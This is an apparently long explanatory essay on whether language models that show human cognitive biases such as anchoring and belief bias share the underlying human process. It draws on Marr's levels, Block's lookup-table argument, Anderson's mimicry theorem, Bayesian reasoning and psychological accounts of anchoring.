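# Cognitive bias in language models: does behaviour that matches people's imply the same internal process?

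## What a cognitive bias is, and three claims a study of a model can make

A cognitive bias is a systematic, reproducible departure of judgements from a stated standard. The standard can be logic, probability theory, or the judgement people give when an irrelevant cue is missing. Much of the research on such biases goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman argued that people estimate probabilities and quantities with a small number of mental shortcuts. These shortcuts usually work well, but they lead different people into the same errors.

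Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make many of these errors too. An irrelevant number can shift their estimates, and they are more likely to call an invalid argument valid if its conclusion sounds right. The same internal process may produce these errors in people and models, but showing that takes more evidence than the matching errors themselves. How much more depends on what one means by a bias.

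### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, including the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, a wheel of fortune was spun in front of the participants to produce a number. The experimenters had secretly rigged it to stop at 10 or 65, as *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* recounts. Participants first said whether the true share was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated it by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

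This is anchoring, the shift of a numerical estimate towards a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one. The definition specifies what the experimenter changes (the number on the wheel), what stays fixed (the question), and which way the answers move, but not what happens in anyone's head. A definition like this, based on how responses change when the input is changed in a controlled way, is called a functional, or operational, definition. The definition of anchoring therefore applies to anything that takes in questions and gives back numbers.

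The usual measure of the effect's size is the anchoring index, the difference between the two median estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. The index depends on which anchors the experimenter picks. To set them consistently, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, had a separate group answer the questions without anchors, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's estimates as the low and high anchors.

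Researchers have applied modified versions of the index to language models. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the typical human value at 0.4 to 0.6 and count a model as clearly anchored on a question if its index exceeds 0.4 and the difference is statistically significant. The most famous anchoring result in psychology, at 0.36, is below this threshold. They also take the absolute value of the index, because some models' estimates moved away from the anchor on a few questions. A model that shifts away from the anchor therefore gets the same score as one that shifts towards it by the same amount, although only the second fits the definition of anchoring.

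Tversky and Kahneman introduced anchoring together with an explanation of the response pattern. They proposed that people start from an initial value and typically adjust it too little. A definition that includes such an explanation is mechanistic, because it defines the bias by the internal states and steps that produce the responses. It doesn't cover the same cases as a definition based on the response pattern alone. In another of their experiments, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median answer of 2,250, while the other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median answer of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little. That clearly fits a definition of anchoring as insufficient adjustment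 from a starting value, but it hardly fits a definition of anchoring as a shift towards a number someone has been shown, because nobody showed the students a partial product.

Psychologists have since proposed other explanations for the wheel result. One is that the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. Another, given in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), is that people avoid extreme adjustments. The functional definition does not depend on which explanation is right.

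### The content effect

The second bias concerns logic. Whether an argument is valid depends on its form alone, yet people tend to judge an argument valid because its conclusion is believable. This is the content effect, which psychologists also call belief bias. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, illustrate it with this syllogism:

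All students read.
Some people who read also write essays.
Therefore some students write essays.

People often accept the argument that all students read, some readers write essays, and therefore some students write essays. It is invalid, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. Replacing "write essays" with "are professors" keeps the same form but changes the conclusion to "some students are professors", which far fewer people accept. In one classic experiment that Lampinen and colleagues cite, participants accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

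The "because" in the definition means that the verdicts change when an experimenter changes how believable the conclusion is but keeps the argument's form the same. This requires no theory of the mind, so the definition is also functional, and one can run the test on a model as easily as on a student.

The two biases are judged by different standards, though. Logic alone shows that a person who accepts the essay argument has made a mistake. A person who answers 25% after seeing a 10 on the wheel is wrong about the United Nations, but the bias shows only when that answer is compared with those of people who saw 65. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of biases in language models, defines a bias as a reproducible deviation from correct answers on tasks where one can compute the correct answer. For anchoring and related biases, however, it scores the shift between answers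 to the same prompt with and without the misleading cue, which suits these biases better.

The cue also has to be irrelevant. A number in a question is often a hint, and using a hint is sensible. The wheel was supposed to ensure that people had no reason to treat the number as a hint. Huang, Bie and colleagues try to do the same for models with prompts such as one that mentions a slot machine stopping on 114 and then asks for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. If the answer shifts, that is hard to defend as good inference. A shift is only an effect until someone has given a reason to call it an error, and Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models*, complain that studies of language models often confuse effects with errors.

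*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, notes the worry that speaking of a model's "cognitive" biases already assumes that its processes are cognitive. A functional definition largely removes this worry, since the label then describes the test and the answers.

### What happens inside a language model

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its one basic operation is to score every token in its vocabulary as a candidate to come next, given the tokens so far. A standard formula turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities proportional to e raised to the logit, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. The program picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats.

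A language model uses a stack of layers to compute logits from the incoming tokens. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the models in *CogBias*, has 80 layers. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer then updates the list at every position in the text. These lists are the model's activations. Each layer first applies attention, which brings information from earlier positions into each position's list. The model calculates how much to take from each earlier position anew for each text. The layer then does a further calculation on each position's list separately. After the last layer, the model computes the logits for the next token from the list at the final position.

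Suppose a prompt mentions a wheel that stopped at 65 and then asks about the United Nations. The 65 appears early in the prompt, and the model produces its answer at the end. Within the model, information moves between positions only through attention, so if the 65 affects the answer, its effect travels through particular layers and positions. Researchers with access to the activations can look for that route.

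The model's weights are the numbers that govern all these calculations. Developers set them during training and then leave them fixed, whereas the activations differ with every text. A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people talk to in a chatbot, by training it further on instructions and suitable replies, often with ratings of the replies as well.

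### Three claims

Researchers could ask a model the United Nations question many times, with 10 as the anchor in half of the prompts and 65 in the other half. They might then want to make any of the following claims, listed from weakest to strongest.

1. **The response claim.** The model shows the response pattern that defines the bias. Here, its estimates are higher after 65 than after 10.

2. **The internal-cause claim.** Identified internal states of the model, say the activations at certain positions in certain layers, cause that pattern.

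3. **The shared-process claim.** The states and steps that cause the pattern in the model correspond, at a stated level of description, to those that cause it in people.

Many behavioural studies need only the first claim, and the careful ones say so. Huang, Bie and colleagues describe their measures as a way to compare models with people "without presuming an identical underlying cognitive process". *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), which proposes batteries of bias tests for AI systems, likewise says that the tests' value is not in proving that machines think like humans, but adds that the underlying mechanisms differ from human ones. That may well be true, but it is also a claim about process, and a battery of questions and answers does not establish whether the mechanisms differ.

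A response claim can be that a model shows a bias, or more specifically that it shows the bias under the same conditions as people. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) reports that models told to act like humans reproduced human biases. But when the prompts did not mention biases explicitly, the models in most cases did not match how people's bias varied with the complexity of the preceding dialogue.

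**The first claim can hold without the second.** The internal-cause claim is that particular states inside the model cause the bias, which is more than the trivial fact that its answers come from a calculation on different numbers. Suppose researchers find a layer where a simple classifier can tell from the activations, without error, whether the prompt contained 10 or 65. If they overwrite that information and the estimates don't change, the model is as anchored as before, but its answers don't depend on the information at that layer, so the researchers have not found the cause. Later sections describe probes, which read activations, and steering and activation patching, which change them. Outsiders cannot use these tools on some models. *CogBias* had access to GPT-4o-mini only through OpenAI's interface, so the response claim was the only one of the three it could test directly on that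 model.

**The second claim can hold without the third.** Suppose researchers take the activations at the anchor's position from a run with 10, put them into a run with 65, and the estimate drops from 45 to 25, which shows that they have located a cause. Suppose also that these activations only raise the logits of numbers close to the anchor, because answers in the training text often repeat numbers from their questions, while people start from the anchor, reason towards a more plausible number and stop too early. Both explanations are invented for this example, but if they were true, the model and the person would give the same answers by different steps, and even a full account of the model's internals would not support the shared-process claim.

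How a bias works is also easily confused with where it came from. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) traces biases in models to the imitation of human behaviour, and suggests that even scientific articles that describe a behaviour as a bias may teach models to reproduce it. If that is right, the human bias helped cause the model's. The model still need not go through the same steps as people, because it can learn to copy an outcome through a different process.

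### The same process, at which level?

The shared-process claim must specify a level of description, because without one it has no definite meaning. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to language models, using bird flight as an analogy.

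| Level | Question | Bird flight | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Aerodynamics: lift, drag, thrust | Predicting the next token |
| Algorithmic | With what representations and steps does it approximate the solution? | Patterns of flapping and soaring | Learned representations and procedures |
| Implementation | What physically carries out those steps? | Muscles, bones, feathers | Artificial neurons, weights, circuits |

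At the level of implementation, a person and a model never share a process, since one runs on brain cells and the other on computer chips. At the computational level, they match easily if the description is broad enough. For example, both estimate an unknown quantity from background knowledge and the information in the question. A more exact description can distinguish them. Ku and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4, asked to count the letters in a list, was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is much more frequent in text. This makes sense for a system trained on prediction, but a person counting letters has no comparable reason to find 29 harder.

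Most of the real disagreement concerns the algorithmic level, and the wheel experiment shows why responses alone do not settle it. Suppose one person had given both medians, 25 and 45. At least two algorithms could produce them. One takes a weighted average, with a weight of 0.64 on the person's unanchored guess, about 33.6, and 0.36 on the anchor. (The weight on the anchor is the anchoring index.) The other starts at the anchor, moves towards 33.6 in small steps, and stops after 64% of the distance, which leads from 10 up to 25 and from 65 down to 45. Because the two algorithms give the same answers here, telling them apart requires a condition under which their answers would differ. Time pressure might be one, since it could cut a series of steps short but has no obvious bearing on a fixed average.

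Both algorithms can still be described as "combining the anchor with prior knowledge", and at that level of detail they are the same process. The description is legitimate, but nearly any system that shows anchoring would fit it, so finding that a model fits it tells us very little. A useful claim that two systems share a process has to specify the level of description and be detailed enough at that level that it could turn out to be false.

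Ku and colleagues point out that neural networks blur the line between the levels of algorithm and implementation, so an explanation of how a model arrives at an estimate may have to combine the two. They also mention that some cognitive scientists would divide the algorithmic level into the algorithm and the architecture it runs on. On that view, a person and a model might average in the same way on very different architectures, and whether they shared a process would again depend on whether "process" meant the algorithm or the architecture.

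### The word "functional"

In research on biases in models, "functional" often means "in behaviour only". Calling a model functionally anchored in this sense makes the response claim and no claim about the internal process. In the philosophy of mind, the word also covers internal states. Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is: what causes it, which other states it causes, and what behaviour results. A functionalist would count the averager and the early stopper above as different, even though they give the same answers, because their intermediate states play different roles. Schedl and colleagues use the word in a third sense, roughly "useful", when they say that researchers overlook the "functional aspects" of cognitive effects.

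These senses are easy to confuse when one phrase can carry more than one of them. *CogBias* looks for directions associated with biased answers in the activations of two models, Llama and Qwen. The two models' directions are almost unrelated, yet subtracting them reduces bias at similar rates in both. Huang, Zhang and colleagues take this to suggest "shared functional organization". The phrase could just restate the result, that similar interventions have similar effects on the two models' answers. It could also mean that states inside the two models play the same causal roles, which is a much stronger claim, and similar rates of reduction are only weak evidence for it.

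## Arguments for and against inferring the process from the behaviour

Suppose a model's estimates move towards an anchor on question after question, by about as much as people's do. Is that a reason to think the model arrives at its estimates the way people do? Philosophers and psychologists argued over the general form of this question decades before language models existed, mostly about intelligence and mental imagery. Some of their arguments are even stronger for biases than for the original cases, and others hardly apply.

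### The same answers by different steps

The simplest argument from behaviour to process commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The argument is that a model using the human process would shift its estimates towards the anchor, so a model whose estimates shift this way must be using that process. This doesn't follow, because something else could have produced the shift. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) argue that researchers across the cognitive sciences often reason this way when they make claims about the mind because a model's performance approximates human behaviour or brain activity.

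Matching behaviour cannot prove that a model and a person share an internal process, because the inference is logically invalid, for biases as for anything else. It can still be a good inference. A doctor who infers measles from a rash uses the same invalid form, but the diagnosis is reasonable if few other illnesses produce that rash. Similarly, the strength of the evidence from a match in behaviour depends on how many other processes would have produced it.

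The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished between weak and strong equivalence of systems. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) explains the distinction with current AI in mind. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and the same functional architecture, meaning the same basic operations. The averager and the early stopper from the wheel example may be weakly equivalent but are not strongly equivalent.

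Richardson and colleagues think that strong equivalence is too strict a standard for comparing systems as different as a brain and a computer. They propose a looser one made up of seven features of problem-solving, such as trying and revising, tolerating uncertainty and being answerable to other people. That standard may suit scientific research or painting, but it is little help with anchoring, since a person who answers a question about the United Nations in a few seconds shows hardly any of these features.

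Their example of a system that is at most weakly equivalent to people is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues trained further on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices on tasks outside its training data better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still matches people's choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it does not use what the instructions mean. It also stops matching them when researchers reword a task so that it means something different to people, so strictly it is not even weakly equivalent. Bias experiments test only a small number of the possible prompts, and a match in them could also fail on other prompts. Researchers therefore have to infer even weak equivalence.

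In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that two systems could match on every input and still differ in a way that matters, because whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type within an hour in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out its second line. When the person replies, it searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because everything clever in its replies is the programmers' work.

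The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences per hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were defining intelligence and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. That reply does not help much with language models, because whether a given model shares a process with people is an empirical question, and an explanation that needs more storage than the universe could hold is not a serious alternative.

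A much smaller machine can reproduce a bias. A table with 100 entries could answer 50 anchoring questions with two anchors each. A still smaller program could move any guess 36% of the way towards the last number in the prompt, and it would show anchoring even on new questions. A program that ignored the premises and answered "valid" whenever the conclusion sounded true would show an extreme form of the content effect. It is reasonable to infer something about the process behind an hour of good conversation because there are so many possible conversations, but that reason doesn't apply to a bias, which such simple programs can produce.

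### Anderson's mimicry result

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people store visual images in a picture-like form or as propositions, abstract statements about what is where. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not settle the matter. An experiment can test a representation only together with the processes that work on it, and a change in the processes can offset a change in the representation.

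His proof uses three kinds of process. E encodes a stimulus S into an internal representation, T transforms one representation into another, and D turns a representation into a response. Now take a rival theory with a different form of representation, and let f translate each representation in the original theory into its counterpart in the rival. The translation has to be one-to-one, so that it loses no distinctions, and there must be a way to compute it backwards, written f⁻¹. The rival theory then needs these processes:

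E′(S) = f(E(S))

T′(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D′(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

When the rival theory runs from stimulus to response, each f meets an f⁻¹ and the two cancel:

D′(T′(E′(S))) = D(T(E(S)))

Two theories can describe different internal processes and still predict the same response to every stimulus. For instance, in one theory of anchoring, people might store the anchor as an ordinary quantity and average it with their own guess, while in a rival theory they store its logarithm. Given an anchor of 65, people in the rival theory would store about 4.17, convert it back to 65 to do the averaging, store the logarithm of the result, and convert that back to answer. Both theories predict an estimate of 45.

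Anderson extends the result to reaction times. The rival theory takes one step for each step of the original, so its timing also matches if the extra translation is fast enough. He admits that better knowledge of physiology might rule out such speed, but adds that a rival theory can often do without the translation. In one experiment, people had to decide whether a tilted letter was normal or mirror-reversed. According to an image theory, they rotate a grid of filled and empty cells in small steps until the letter is upright. According to a propositional theory, they hold a list of line segments and their angles, and change the angles in small steps. Both theories predict that people take longer when the letter is more tilted.

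Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He alleged five fallacies, including the idea that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. Anderson had stated this as a condition and thought that images and propositions met it, but many pairs of theories will not. If people remember the exact anchor under one theory and only that it was high under another, the states of the two theories cannot be matched one-to-one, and an experimenter could tell the theories apart by comparing anchors of 65 and 85.

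The theorem covers errors as well as correct answers, so it applies to biases. But it weakens the shared-process claim less than one might expect, because the mimic goes through the same sequence of steps on differently coded material. A model that matched people in this way would share their process at the level of the steps and differ only in the coding. Anderson sympathised with people who felt that the distinction between two theories that differ in this way becomes almost meaningless.

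He also thought that "decisive physiological data" could settle what behaviour cannot, though he did not expect to get such data from the brain. Researchers with access to a language model have a large advantage over the psychologists of 1978 because they can record all of the model's activations, but they have no equivalent record for the human brain.

### Why a match might still be evidence

One argument for inferring a shared process is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. A single process in people and models would explain why they make the same mistakes, and it seems simpler than two. Anderson accepted simplicity as a criterion for choosing between theories that behaviour cannot distinguish, although he found it unfortunately subjective. Anchoring presents another difficulty because psychologists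 have several competing explanations of it in people, so saying that the model does what people do does not yet identify a process that could be the best explanation.

Because biases are errors, sharing them should be better evidence of a shared process than sharing correct answers. A teacher suspects copying when two students give the same wrong answers, but not when they give the same right ones, which they probably share because the answers are right. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, draw a related distinction between a human-level system, which is at least as accurate as people, and a human-like one, which shows similar errors and uncertainty even if it is less accurate overall. How much a shared error counts depends on how many other errors were possible. An estimate can only shift towards an anchor or away from it, so a match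 in direction is weak evidence, like two students giving the same wrong answer to a true-or-false question. It would be much more surprising if, out of 50 questions, the same ones produced large shifts in both people and a model.

Language models may well have copied such errors from human text, though, and they could do so without repeating the faulty reasoning behind them. One could still argue for a shared process because human thinking lies behind both sets of answers, but text mostly records what people concluded. Richardson and colleagues point out that writers rarely record their trials and abandoned approaches, so the training data contain traces of human thought but omit much of the process. Some writers do spell out their steps, and a model can learn to write similar ones, but the reasoning it writes often fails to reflect the computation that produced its answer.

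Block describes a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. Jones's moves look like a grandmaster's because he copies them from one, and he does no chess thinking at all. Similarly, training on human text makes a match in biases less surprising whether or not the model shares the human process, so the match is weaker evidence that it does.

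*Contravariance Theory* (2026) recounts a more general reason to expect shared processes, which Cao and Yamins gave in 2024. The harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other in important respects. For example, there are many ways to build something that floats, but far fewer to build something that crosses the Atlantic in a week. *Contravariance Theory* calls the original idea informal, because it did not mathematically define difficulty or the number of solutions, and supplies a precise version. Nayebi had shown that two minimal systems whose performance approaches the best possible on the same tasks must have an invertible mapping between them. *Contravariance Theory* adds that for certain kinds of neural network this mapping is linear, so one network's internal quantities are weighted sums of the other's.

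The word "minimal" matters here because a system with more parts than it needs may do a task in many ways. Whether a brain or a large language model is minimal in the required sense is a separate question. Anderson's proof also starts from an invertible mapping. He used it to argue that behaviour cannot tell two theories apart, whereas in *Contravariance Theory* the mapping is the resemblance to be explained. The two positions are compatible because systems can differ in coding at one level of description and be the same at another.

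I doubt that the argument from difficulty gets far with a bias taken by itself, since the one-line program above already produces anchoring.

A defender can reply that a bias is a by-product of solving a hard problem, such as estimating unknown quantities from general knowledge, and that two systems that solve the problem in the same way would share the bias. That may be true of some biases, but pressure to succeed constrains only the parts of a solution that success depends on, and accurate estimation does not depend on being swayed by the number on a wheel of fortune. Predicting human text is different, because a model does better at it by reproducing people's errors. Even so, the model does not need to use the same process as people to reproduce them.

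### How much a match should change one's mind

Probability theory makes it easier to weigh these considerations. Let H be the hypothesis that a model and people share a process at some stated level, R the hypothesis that their processes differ, and E the evidence. Bayes' theorem then takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(H | E) / P(R | E) = P(H) / P(R) × P(E | H) / P(E | R)

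The likelihood ratio compares how strongly the two hypotheses predicted the evidence. In an example with invented numbers, a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 4 in favour of a shared process, a probability of 20%. She first checks whether the model shows anchoring at all. She then tests for a process signature, meaning that the bias strengthens, weakens or reverses under conditions that only one account of the process predicts.

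| Finding | Probability if the process is shared | Probability if it differs | Likelihood ratio | Odds, starting from 1 to 4 | Probability of a shared process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model shows anchoring | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The signature appears | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The signature does not appear | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1 to 16 | about 6% |

The match does not change the odds, because it had a 90% probability under both the shared-process hypothesis and its rival. The signature multiplies the odds of a shared process by four, bringing them to 1 to 1. Another signature with the same probabilities would raise them to 4 to 1, but only if the two tests are independent under each hypothesis. Rewordings of one test are not independent, so twenty of them would not multiply the odds by four twenty times.

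The 0.2 is the hardest number to justify. "A different process" covers many rival explanations, so this probability is an average across them, weighted by how plausible each one is. Suppose half the weight belongs to the explanation that the model picked up the signature itself from human text, and that this explanation also predicts the signature at 0.8. If the others predict it at 0.2, the average is 0.5, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.6. Researchers therefore learn more from a signature that a model is unlikely to have picked up from human text.

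In these terms, affirming the consequent means considering how probable the behaviour is if the model shares the human process, P(E | H), but ignoring how probable it is under a rival process, P(E | R). Anderson's perfect mimic would produce any behavioural result with the same probability as the human process, giving a likelihood ratio of 1, so only its prior plausibility or evidence from inside the system can count against it. Block's conversation machine would also pass every behavioural test, but its prior odds in a real investigation are close to zero.

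### Is the pattern all there is to a bias?

Some philosophers would consider the internal process irrelevant to whether a model has a bias, because on a dispositional view, having a mental trait just means being disposed to behave in certain ways. Block discusses Gilbert Ryle, who held that brittleness is just the fact of breaking easily, not a cause of breaking. He also quotes Michael Dummett, who would credit a Martian or a robot with an implicit knowledge of a language if it behaved as speakers do, however different its internal mechanisms. Daniel Dennett similarly holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer reliably predicts what it does. By the same reasoning, a model whose estimates stably shift towards anchors has the anchoring bias, whatever process causes the shift.

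Under a functional definition of bias, a lookup table can have a bias. Block could rely on the common intuition that a lookup table is not intelligent, because the ordinary concept of intelligence, unlike that of bias, partly concerns where the behaviour comes from. He imagines the programmers giving the machine the replies of his Aunt Bertha. If she is easily swayed by anchors, the machine's answers will shift towards anchors too, and it would be odd to deny that the machine has the bias.

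The shared-process claim, however, is about why a system has a bias. Glass and dry biscuits are both brittle, but we can still ask whether they break for the same reason. The answer matters to anyone who wants to change the disposition, because damp air softens a biscuit but not glass. Likewise, a warning that helps people resist an anchor may not help a model if its estimates shift for another reason.

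A dispositionalist can reply that the response to damp air is also a disposition, so a complete list would include it. Block argues that two systems could have all the same dispositions and still work differently inside. In practice, nobody has the complete list, so researchers need a hypothesis about the process to predict responses they have not tested.

### Mistakes in the other direction

Researchers can also be too quick to deny that a model resembles people. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), asks when differences in behaviour reflect deep differences in capacity and when they are only superficial. Performance is how well a system does on a test, and competence is its underlying capacity to do well under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a nervous student who knows the material may perform badly.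 Millière and Rathkopf, in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), complain that researchers who apply this distinction to language models warn that a good score may hide a lack of competence, but seldom that a bad score may hide competence.

Millière and Rathkopf call this neglect of side factors auxiliary oversight. One such factor is an extra demand in the test itself. Hu and Frank asked models which is the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers skipped the question and compared the probabilities they assigned to the two sentences. A model can be sensitive to grammar and still be poor at answering questions about it. Tests of the content effect have the same weakness. A model that accepts the argument about students who write essays may be bad at logic, or it may take "Is this valid?"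 to mean "Is the conclusion true?", as people can too.

A comparison between people and models can also mislead if one group gets more help with the task. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had been given no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

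A model's answer can also depend on how much computation it does first. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can repeat an internal processing step a variable number of times. It had to complete a sentence by naming what was too big when someone put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars. It favoured "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more. A bias might likewise appear in a model's immediate answers and disappear when the model has more steps to work with.

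Mechanisms can also interfere with each other. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Even after the network had formed a general circuit for solving the problem, memorised answers kept hurting its performance on new sums until a later phase of training removed them. Interference could hide a bias as well as an ability. If developers trained a model to give stock answers to famous trick questions, whatever produces anchoring might remain but affect only its answers to unfamiliar questions.

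The other error that Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's strategy because it differs from the human one. They argue that a model with a general algorithm for addition is competent at addition even if people use a different algorithm, whereas a giant table of memorised sums is not, because it fails on new ones. Block likewise imagines Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours, and he calls it crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument excludes at least one kind of process, the lookup table, without requiring a human one. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, make a similar argument about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They count this as a form of reasoning, though it appears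 fundamentally different from people's, and would rather ask whether it is human-level than whether it is human-like.

This defends a model's abilities, but it does not support the shared-process claim. If a model's process is general and reliable but unlike the human one, the claim is false, though the model is no less capable. Likewise, a bias with a non-human cause still skews the model's estimates and will mislead anyone who relies on them.

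Comparisons can also go wrong when researchers misjudge how people perform. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for scoring non-human performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Ying and colleagues had 117 people judge items from nine AI benchmarks, and on average people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about supportive language, they agreed 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A model could lose points on such a test for answering exactly as people do.

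Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model to find out whether a side factor caused a failure. They add that researchers can decode a feature or circuit from a network even when it contributes little to what the network does.

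## What experiments on people show about the processes behind their biases

Claiming that a model and people share a process requires an account of what happens in people as well as inside the model. Psychologists disagree about the process in people for both anchoring and the content effect, though they agree much more about the response patterns. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* describes anchoring as one of the best-established phenomena in psychology, but says that psychologists still do not fully understand why it occurs.

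### Four accounts of anchoring

In most anchoring experiments, including the wheel experiment, people make a comparison and then an estimate. For instance, they judge whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 1,200 miles, and then estimate its length. There are at least four accounts of how the number in the comparison could affect the estimate, and each implies different observable signs of the process.

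| Account | What the anchor does | Process signature |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | People start at the anchor, move away in steps and stop too early | More time or effort reduces anchoring |
| Selective accessibility | The comparison brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and people use them in the estimate | Anchoring shrinks when those facts have no bearing on the estimate |
| Scale distortion | The anchor changes which number seems right for a given size | Anchoring affects only answers on the anchor's scale, and later numbers on that scale weaken it |
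| Number priming | The number stays in mind and comes up as a possible answer | Any number works if people paid attention to it |

### Do people adjust from the anchor?

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust too little from a starting number, but left open how they adjust and why they stop. Epley and Gilovich later described the process as a loop, and *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) sets out its steps. A person checks whether the current number seems plausible. If it doesn't, she moves it up or down and checks again, stopping at the first number that does. Suppose she would believe any length for the Mississippi between 1,800 and 3,000 miles. She stops near 1,800 if she starts from 1,200, and near 3,000 if she starts from 5,000.

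If people make estimates by adjusting from an anchor in steps, those who try harder should take more steps and end up further from it. For decades, though, paying participants for accuracy made little or no difference, and many psychologists concluded that people do not adjust at all. Epley and Gilovich (2001) argued in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* that people do adjust, but from anchors they come up with themselves. For example, someone asked when George Washington became president may think of 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, know that the answer is later, and count upwards. When participants described how they had reached their estimates, they mentioned adjusting only when they had generated the anchor themselves. In Epley and Gilovich's later experiments, incentives increased adjustment from self-generated anchors but not from provided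 ones.

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, thought that people adjust both from anchors they generate themselves and from anchors an experimenter provides. They argued that trying harder moves an estimate away from the anchor only if the person thinks she hasn't moved far enough. Someone who sees the number 500,000 and guesses that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs may, when offered money for accuracy, worry that she has gone too far or in the wrong direction, whereas someone who started from 10 would not. In their experiments, incentives did push estimates further from the anchor when people were certain which way to adjust, even if the experimenter had provided the anchor. Earlier experiments in which incentives failed to move estimates are therefore poor evidence that people do not adjust.

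Time pressure is a more direct test, and it might also distinguish the averager from the early stopper in the wheel example. Röseler and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses and analyses, then ran four studies with 898 participants, all using provided anchors. None of the studies showed that time affected anchoring.

The first of these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because its time limit did not make people answer faster. In it, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, and about half of them had two minutes for 30 questions. Anchoring was strong, and the limit did not significantly increase it. But most people with the limit answered only 12 to 17 questions, in a median of 124 seconds, while nearly everyone else answered all 30, in a median of 266 seconds. Both groups therefore spent roughly nine seconds on each question, and they reported about the same time pressure.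 Two of the other studies used unusual response formats that produced mixed anchoring effects or none, so they are poor tests of what strengthens anchoring. The remaining study provides the strongest evidence against the adjustment account. It used classic anchoring questions with a time limit for each one, and people showed anchoring, but the limit did not make it stronger.

Röseler and colleagues would discard the current adjustment model, though they still consider models of this type the most promising. The evidence on self-generated anchors has weakened too. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one failed and one mixed attempt to replicate Epley and Gilovich's work. In the failed attempt, warning people about anchoring did not make them adjust further.

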